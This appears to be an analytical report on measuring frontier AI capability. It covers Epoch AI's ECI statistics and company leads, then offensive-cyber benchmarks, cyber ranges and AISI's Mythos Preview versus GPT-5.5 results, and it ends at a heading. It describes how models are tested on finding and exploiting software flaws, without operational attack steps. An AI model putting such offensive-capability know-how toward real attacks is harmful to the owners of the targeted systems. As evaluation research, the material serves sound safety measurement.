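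Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 60% on test X and 20% on test Y. Model B was tested only on X and scored 40%, while model C was tested only on Y and also scored 40%. If both curves have a slope of 0.1, A's two scores imply that Y is 17.9 points harder than X. B and C got the same score, so C must be 17.9 points more capable than B.

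That estimate depends entirely on A, the only link between the two tests. If A had scored 25% on Y through luck, C's estimated lead over B would shrink to 15 points. In the real data, many models link the benchmarks, so one lucky score distorts the estimate less.

Epoch AI also estimates a slope for each benchmark. A model's expected score on the ARC-AGI puzzles rises from 20% to 80% with a gain of about 13 ECI points. The same rise on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, takes about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply, but only when their ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty.

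Epoch AI calculates ability from scores alone, with no assumptions about how it relates to a model's release date, developer or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and it allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. If scores around 50% typically vary by ten percentage points, estimating a model's ability from a single result has a standard error of about two ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about five on one as shallow as WeirdML.

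In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the curve. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified error margins and direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI now draws several thousand complete sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, favouring sets that make the observed scores more probable. A model's ECI is its average ability over all the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which its ability is higher. Previously, Epoch AI looked for the single set of values that came closest to the scores, then repeated the fit on randomly resampled results to get the intervals.

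The curve depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so it doesn't determine the scale. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling every difference and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

These two anchor models have no error margin, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Intervals tend to be wider further from the anchors, partly because any error in the size of a point grows with distance. In data from September 2026, the interval for GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, was 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's was 6.4.

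The anchors are arbitrary, so a score of 174 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that when the index was launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person.

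### From points to months

In September, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of 13 models that each set a record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All 13 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 26 days (365/14).

The gap in months depends on the rate of progress used to calculate it. Models without this reasoning step had improved by only 6 points a year, while Epoch AI earlier estimated progress since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. The last row of the table uses just two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which set records 67 days and five points apart.

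| Basis | Points per year | Days per point | A five-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 61 | 10 months |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 26 | 4.3 months |
| All record-setting models since April 2024 | 15 | 24 | 4.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 13 | 2.2 months |

Using 14 or 15 makes little difference. But if progress has recently doubled in speed, as the last row suggests, every lead in months is half as long as the usual conversion gives. Two models are too few to establish a doubling. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, who reported Fable 5.2's record in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, noted that it was above the trend and called it "just one data point". The September line predicts a score of about 168 for Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored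 174, at the upper edge of that interval.

A gap in months also doesn't predict when the rival will catch up. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 with a lead of five points, or about four months, over Astra. About eight days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and Hong described the two as the models at the top of the ECI. OpenAI can't have built a new model in eight days, so when Fable 5.2 came out it must already have had a model close behind that the public scores did not yet include.

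Release dates alone can make one company look ahead of an equally capable one. Suppose two companies both improve by 14 points a year and each releases a model every four months, with their releases staggered by two months. Whichever released last will lead by 2.3 points, or two months of progress, until the other's next release, so the lead will change hands every two months.

Subtracting the progress expected between the two release dates corrects for this. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after Astra, and the trend predicts a gain of 2.6 points in that time. The remaining 2.4 points, or about nine weeks of progress at that rate, is a fairer measure of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

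### How large a lead has to be

In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. The unrounded gap is 0.77 points, or 20 days. Fable 5 was 47 days newer, so after the same correction for release dates, OpenAI is about four weeks ahead.

Neither figure is worth much, because the error is several times larger than the gap. The 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is

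√(1.95² + 1.80²) ≈ 2.7 points.

With 90% probability, Fable 5 was between 3.6 points behind and 5.1 points ahead, which is equivalent to between three months behind and more than four months ahead. The probability that Fable 5 was the more capable model is about 61%.

Some of the error in two leading models' scores is common to both. If Epoch AI has misjudged the size of a point, or the difficulty of a benchmark both models were tested on, both scores move in the same direction and the gap changes little. The Bayesian method accounts for this. In November, Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

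Fable 5.1 was three points behind Astra in October. If it was still about that far behind under the new method, a 99% probability that Astra is ahead implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the gap. A lead would then need to be a little over two points, or nearly two months, to be 95% certain. This is much more precise than the September intervals suggest at first sight.

These probabilities hold only if the statistical model is right. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out one arbitrary choice. Epoch AI's probability distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points above it. A model's other results limit the effect, which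 is largest for the best models because they get most of the perfect scores.

### Why snapshots must not be mixed

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can move the scores of others. Between Lee's September figures and Mantell and Stewart's October ones, GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. Someone who compared Astra's October score with Fable 5.1's September score would find a five-point gap and report a lead of more than four months instead of two or three.

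The order of the models can also change. In data that Epoch AI published when the newest models were from December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3, and Google's lead of about seven weeks had disappeared without either company changing its model. Even the switch to the Bayesian method, which Bogaart and colleagues regard as a minor change for frontier models, moved scores by about one point on average, which is more than the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

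### Whether one number is enough

The ECI assumes that a single general ability explains how well a model does on every benchmark. If models had many unrelated abilities, a lead in months would be an average that didn't match any difference a user would notice.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested a similar assumption on Artificial Analysis' results from July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some models appear several times at different effort settings. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu also calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 79.4% of that variation, so a single number can summarise most of the differences.

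Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance, and two failed. One was that benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tasks, such as GDPval and Terminal-Bench, would form a separate ability once the analysis controlled for release date. They did not, which supports using a single index. The other was that controlling for release date would lower the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5%, which is too near the threshold to suggest that release date doesn't matter.

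Release date is the main reason for caution, because it accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any sample that spans several generations will show a strong general ability. Two leading models released in the same month share that progress, so they differ largely in their particular strengths.

If one component explains 79.4% of the variation, the remaining 20.6% means that a model's score on an average benchmark will typically differ from the score its general ability predicts by about 0.45 standard deviations (√0.206). That is small compared with the gap between an old model and a new one. But if two leading models are only 0.1 standard deviations apart in general ability, their strengths on individual benchmarks will often determine which one scores higher.

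Zhu also tested whether several factors predict better than one, by hiding each benchmark of paid work in turn and predicting its scores from the other 11. With the best-fitting methods, using several factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. The gain is small, but its 95% interval, from 0.019 to 0.055, excludes zero. The same methods also predicted the other eight benchmarks better with several factors. Methods based on decision trees did better with a single factor. The scores therefore probably reflect more than one ability, but a second or third adds little to predictions across the whole range of models.

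A general ability among AI models may partly reflect how developers build them. Most people find the early ARC-AGI puzzles easy but would do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single index could rank people and those models correctly on both tests.

The differences between companies are easier to see in a comparison of just two benchmarks. Amin paired the scores of 34 models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and GPQA Diamond. The correlation was 0.72, so a model's coding score accounts for about half of the variation in its science score (0.72² = 0.52). The best-fitting line was

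GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4.

For a model that scores 70% on SWE-bench, this predicts 82% on GPQA, with a 95% prediction interval of 16 points either way. Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on GPQA than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points below its prediction. Each extra point on SWE-bench went with 1.15 extra points on GPQA among Google's models but only 0.23 among DeepSeek's. However, Amin based these estimates on only four to ten models per company.

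Some of this may come from the tests and how they were run. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, and SWE-bench Verified had faulty tasks and leaked answers. Running GPT-5.4 at a higher effort setting moved it 7.8 points towards science relative to the line, more than the average deviation of either Google or Anthropic. But other evidence also shows that companies have different strengths. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the ECI, Claude models do better at software than at mathematics.

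Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in one subject. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In September, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, compared with a general score of 166. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software.

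At the general rate of progress, Astra was therefore seven weeks ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and eleven weeks behind it in software. The conversion to weeks is less exact for a single subject, because Epoch AI scales the subject scores to rise at the same pace as the general index, however fast models actually improve in that subject. The 99% probability that Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 refers to general ability across the benchmarks in the ECI, so a programmer could still have had good reason to choose Fable.

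### The top two companies and the rest

The table lists each company's highest-scoring model in the data Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out. The intervals come from the older method, and the last column uses a rate of 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | ECI | 90% interval | Months behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
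| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6.3 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 9.0 |

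The index shows no clear leader between Anthropic and OpenAI on this date, and neither led for long that autumn. Anthropic was less than a point ahead on September 1. OpenAI then took the lead with Astra, which shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Fable 5.2 led for about a week in November before GPT-6.2 Astra drew level. Sacks's description of companies leapfrogging each other fits these two well, as neither had a public lead in general ability that was both large and lasting.

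The gap between these two companies and the others was more certain. If the errors are independent, the probability that Fable 5 was more capable than Kimi K3 is about 98%, even though their intervals overlap slightly. The length of the lead is much less certain, with a 90% interval of about one to eight months.

Specialisation is also less likely to reverse a gap of this size. Astra scored four points above its general score in mathematics and two points below it in software. Differences like these can easily change the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were within a point of each other, but would less often put Meta or DeepSeek, which were seven points behind, in the lead on a whole subject.

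The order below the top two means little because six companies, from Moonshot to Meta, were within 2.2 points of each other, or less than two months. The Chinese companies' gaps may also be larger than measured. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would raise their scores without improving their other work as much.

Historical dates provide a check on the conversion. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on August 13, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached the same score on March 5, the first model to do so. That puts Google 5.3 months behind, close to the 4.6 months in the table.

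Google's position also depended on its release schedule. Its best model in September came from the cheaper Flash line, and its latest Pro model in the data was from February. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, level with Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leaders. That cut Google's gap to about two and a half months, its smallest since February. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top score again, while Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan and colleagues called an impressive improvement but "still overrated". One release can move a company several months on this scale, so the September gaps between public models shouldn't be read as permanent gaps between companies.

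These gaps leave out cybersecurity, because the general index contains almost no benchmarks on it. Epoch AI fits a separate Cyber-ECI for that subject.

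## How the ability to attack computer systems is tested

Epoch AI built the Cyber-ECI from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. A real attacker also has to find the weakness, and usually has to complete several more steps to reach anything valuable. Two models can be close on one of these skills and far apart on another, so which company appears to lead in cybersecurity depends a good deal on the test used.

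### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems to break into them. Its two main parts are finding a weakness (vulnerability discovery) and turning it into a working attack (exploit development). An exploit makes a program do something its owner never allowed, such as reveal a file or run the attacker's code. Many flaws that can crash a program can't be used this way.

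An exploit is fairly easy to grade. The tester puts a secret string where only a successful attack could reach it, then checks whether the model returns it. Discovery of flaws is harder to grade because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. If a model reports a flaw that isn't in the answer key, the report may be wrong, or the flaw may be real but previously unknown. A newly found flaw also makes a good test only once, since later models may have been trained on text about it.

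The ability to find flaws seems to be more widely shared than the ability to exploit them. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, however. In curl, heavily checked networking software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found just one more flaw, of low severity. The two skills also help each other. A model that can build an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which Epoch AI thinks is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

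### Hacking puzzles

The narrowest tests are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. Cybench has 40 of them, taken from four professional competitions. It used to separate models well. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GPT-5 solved 73.5%, Claude Opus 4 46.9% and DeepSeek R1 16.7%. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview could solve nearly all of the tasks.

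Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on its own puzzles, which have four tiers of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. Even the expert puzzles test only one skill at a time. Each puzzle is also designed to have a solution, a strong hint that isn't available to attackers of real software.

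### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 real software projects. The model gets the code as it stood before the fix and a short description of the flaw, which usually includes its rough location and cause. It must write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

The best result in the paper was 22%, for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. Mythos Preview scored 83% in April 2026, which left later models little room to improve. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to work from, and suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95%. The instructions don't make it clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model can fail a task by crashing the program in some other way.

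The description makes the flaw much easier to find. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the target flaws without it, compared with about 9% with it. Because a crash is enough to pass, CyberGym doesn't show whether a model could have built an attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which requires more than a crash, GLM-5.3 was behind both.

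### Building working exploits

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores how far a model gets towards a full attack, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and the developers' fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns, and the usual protections are on. The scoring scale has 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

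The gap between the models depends heavily on which step is measured. In May, Mythos Preview could trigger 37 of the 41 flaws, GPT-5.5 27, Claude Opus 4.7 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23. If the test had stopped at this step, as CyberGym does, Mythos Preview would have had a clear but unremarkable lead. But it reached the highest step on 18 flaws, while the other three models reached it on none. GPT-5.5 did reach it once in a separate run with OpenAI's own harness.

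*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It passes if it retrieves a secret string by running code it has no permission to run, and if a second AI model agrees that it used the assigned flaw. The paper's main results come from one two-hour attempt per task with the standard protections turned off.

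Mythos Preview passed 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 120 and Opus 4.6 passed 15. The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the test's rules. If break-ins through any flaw had counted, it would have led by only 226 to 210. When Wang and colleagues turned the protections back on and repeated the tasks each model had passed, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45, about twice as many as GPT-5.5's 21.

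By September the scores were much higher. The table gives OpenAI's figures, including those for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | – | 12.5% |

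According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench gives a model credit for each step of the ladder it climbs, and reaching the top counts as all 16 steps. A model that reached the top on half the flaws and got six steps up on the rest would score 69%. Opus 5, which scored 70%, therefore probably completed fewer than 70% of the attacks. Astra scored 100%, which means it reached the top every time.

The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is well below 100%, so the benchmark has less room left than it appears to. Wang and colleagues took most of the benchmark's software flaws from public bug reports, and they don't have a working exploit for every one. Some of the flaws may allow only a crash, which would make those tasks impossible to pass. The researchers told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60–70% of the flaws allow a full attack with the protections off, and Epoch AI sets the maximum at 65%,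 or about 584 tasks.

On that estimate, Astra solved about 65% of the solvable tasks, Sol and Mythos 5.1 about 47%, and Opus 5 about 34%. The order is the same, but the estimated gaps in ability grow. The gap between Astra and Sol grows from 0.53 to 0.76 units, using the S-shaped curve that links ability to score, with a slope of 1.

### The check on recent flaws

All 41 flaws in ExploitBench date from 2024 or later, and all were public before Astra came out. Lee and Brumley also put the benchmark's code and the public models' transcripts online. To check for contamination, OpenAI built a second version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026.

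This version has 20 serious flaws from 13 releases of Chrome. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about, so it can't have remembered them from a write-up.

The fall from 100% to 39% is not a reliable measure of how much of Astra's score came from memory, because the two tests differ in more than the age of the flaws. Lee and Brumley test V8 on its own, in a build made for grading, while OpenAI's version also covers official releases of Chrome. Experts know or strongly suspect that the original flaws allow a full attack. OpenAI warns that some of the new ones may not, so even a perfect model might score below 100%. If eight of the 20 were impossible, for example, Astra's 39% would be 65% of the highest achievable score.

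Scoring may also explain part of Sol's fall from 78.5%. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running the attacker's code, so a model gets no partial credit for completing only some of the steps toward that.

Chance is a smaller factor. With 20 flaws, the margin of error on Astra's 39% score is up to 21 points, which is too small to explain a drop of 61 points.

A cleaner check would compare flaws of the same kind from before and after a model's training data ended, as Wang and colleagues did for CyberGym. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones, so it had no visible advantage from memory. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%, but there were only 142 newer flaws, so the drop could be due to chance or contamination. These were also weaker models on an easier task, and nobody has published the same comparison for Astra.

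The check is more useful for comparing the two models than for measuring contamination. On flaws that were new to both, Astra led Sol by 27.5 points, slightly more than on the original test, where Astra had reached the maximum score. The result undermines the idea that Astra can exploit any browser flaw it is given.

### Whole attacks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must complete a whole attack. The model starts with a foothold on the network and a goal, and has to work out the steps in between. The score is usually the number of steps completed. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a joint test by the British and American institutes, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps, Moonshot's Kimi K3 17 and the leading US models 28.5. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so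 the 11.5-step gap between Kimi and the US models understates the difference in ability. Four closed models had already completed this range, so it is of little use for ranking them.

The security company Irregular tests models for several AI developers. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains that the company began using longer scenarios because single tasks isolate a skill, but an attacker has to chain many skills together. CyScenarioBench, which came out of this work, counts only complete runs, so a model that carries out most of an attack and then gets stuck receives no credit.

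Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra, the newer model, with Sol on short tasks and on these long scenarios. On the short tasks, Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks and Sol 94%. In finding and exploiting flaws, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%. They were nearly level in evasion, or avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. The gap was wider on the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

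CyScenarioBench also allows some comparison between companies, since Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that figures from different developers are comparable. Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Astra scores well above all of them, though Mythos 5 was three months older. The benchmark has ten scenarios, so a difference as small as the one between Mythos Preview and Sol is not meaningful.

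### Searching real products

The tests described so far all use targets with a flaw that somebody planted or already knew about. FrontierCyber, which Irregular introduced in 2026, mostly does not. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the model attacks a real phone, router, database or online service, with its normal defences in place wherever the set-up allows. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, along with a fixed starting position and a budget. Irregular plants no flaws and suggests no route. The model passes if it retrieves a secret that only a successful attack would reveal.

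Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found several unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. These results are better evidence of an ability to discover flaws than any CyberGym score. However, some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so they don't purely test discovery, and Irregular's published totals don't separate these challenges from the rest.

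Irregular has to guess how hard each challenge is before any model tries it, because nobody knows the solution. It sorts the challenges into four bands of estimated difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones. So the lower three bands are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for models. The overall totals don't depend on the bands, and a gap of 52 challenges out of 226 is far too large to be due to chance.

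FrontierCyber is poorly suited to tracking progress from month to month. Once a flaw becomes public, later models might know about it, and once the maker fixes it, models can no longer exploit it. Irregular therefore considers comparisons valid only between models tested on the same version of the suite at the same time. Its September report covers two OpenAI models, so it shows how much OpenAI had improved but not how Anthropic's or Google's models would have performed.

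### Whether a public test of discovery exists

In June, Epoch AI wrote that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well AI finds flaws in source code. One attempt, *BountyBench* (2025), covers the whole process from finding a flaw to repairing it, but has only 40 tasks. The closest test Epoch AI could find was a private one of Anthropic's, in which Mythos 5 crashed the target program in 80% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%.

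*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a public test of 920 tasks. In each task, the model gets only a project's code and the means to build and run it, and it has to find a flaw, prove it with a crash and then write a fix. With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 39.7%.

The spending limit accounts for much of that spread, because Opus cost more per word. Without the limit, Opus 4.6 reached 66.3%, nearly the same as GPT-5.4 with it. On this benchmark, the answer to which model is best at finding flaws therefore depends on whether spending is capped at $10.

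Any flaw counts, which makes the task easier than it sounds because large old programs tend to have several. GPT-5.4 found and fixed the specific flaw that Shi and colleagues had on record in only 22.2% of tasks. The benchmark also covers only errors in handling memory, mostly because software can detect them automatically.

The models of early 2026 scored well below the test's maximum. It is uncertain whether Astra and Mythos 5.2 would too, given how well Mythos 5 did on Anthropic's similar test. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* covers newer models, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. It measures recall, the share of the known flaws in some code that a model finds. Its chart runs only from 20% to 70%, which suggests the models are still some way from finding every flaw. But depthfirst sells security tools, and one of the models in the chart is its own.

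### General ability and cyber ability

The September figures suggest that a general index isn't enough to show which model leads in cyber skill. Claude Opus 5 was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index and 15 points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it was behind Sol on all three cyber tests in OpenAI's table, by 43 points on SRE-Bench. Safeguards may have held Opus back on some tasks, and OpenAI chose the tests, but Opus's general lead clearly didn't carry over to them. Similarly, Kimi K3 was about four months behind the leader on the ECI, yet The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a large gap on offensive cyber tasks.

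Moonshot has tried to separate the two abilities. When it prepared the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for release as an open-weight model in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the in-house test the company used to measure the effect. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with protections on. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to build a working exploit.

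A version of the model trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model still scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. So a developer may be able to lower a model's cyber score while keeping its coding at the frontier, and readers couldn't tell this from the coding score alone.

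The effect was small, though. The old Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new model scored almost 48 points higher even without the attack material, presumably because it had become a much better programmer. Judging by these figures, general training contributed far more to the skill than the specialised data did.

Even the 9.5-point drop may not be real. Constantin also gives 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and all four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If the test is that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks without the data, which could easily be chance. The jump from 7 to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

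## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: one comparison read two ways

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks apart in April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave both the same cyber tests. The two models scored almost the same in AISI's first results, so many people concluded that Anthropic's lead was already gone. Two weeks later, AISI published better results for Mythos Preview, and the lead looked real again.

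### Three sets of results in five weeks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had two cyber ranges that spring. In "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview could not complete the harder range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part.

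AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on April 30. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs and also averaged about 22 steps. On expert-level hacking puzzles, it scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. In its earlier report, AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert puzzles. That is 4.4 points higher than its later score, a larger difference than the 2.8 points between the two models.

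Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 was already on sale to the public, with safeguards, while only about 40 organisations could use Mythos Preview.

On May 13, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in training). That checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI also raised GPT-5.5's number of completions of "The Last Ones" from 2 to 3 without explaining the change.

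The newer checkpoint was new to AISI, but Epoch AI identifies it as the version that Project Glasswing's partners had been able to use since April 7. The April 30 comparison was therefore between the GPT-5.5 that OpenAI was selling and an unfinished Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Mythos Preview, partners' version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", complete runs | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
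| "Cooling Tower", complete runs | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AISI's expert puzzles | 68.6% | – | 71.4% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | – | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | – | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |

### How little ten runs prove

Chance could easily produce the rise from 3 completions to 6, even though it looks like a doubling of ability. Together, the two checkpoints completed 9 of their 20 runs on "The Last Ones". If those successes had fallen at random among the runs, Fisher's exact test gives a 37% chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 (a two-sided *p* of 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5% before they call a difference significant.

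With ten runs per model, a model that succeeds three times differs statistically significantly only from one that succeeds at least nine times. AISI would need 40 to 50 runs per model to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. It presumably did only ten because each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

The same arithmetic weakens the claim, made in April, that the two models were tied. After 2 successes in 10 runs, GPT-5.5's true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A result of 3 successes against 2 is compatible with two equal models, but also with one that succeeds twice as often as the other.

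The 3 to 0 split on "Cooling Tower" isn't significant either (*p* = 0.21), but it adds some evidence because it points the same way as the other range. If the partners' version had been no better than GPT-5.5, results this favourable to it on both ranges would have come up roughly 10% of the time. A lead is therefore more likely than not, but 20 runs per model are too few to justify changing one's mind about Anthropic and OpenAI. Tests with hundreds of tasks are more informative, but their results in May conflicted.

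### The fullest case for a tie

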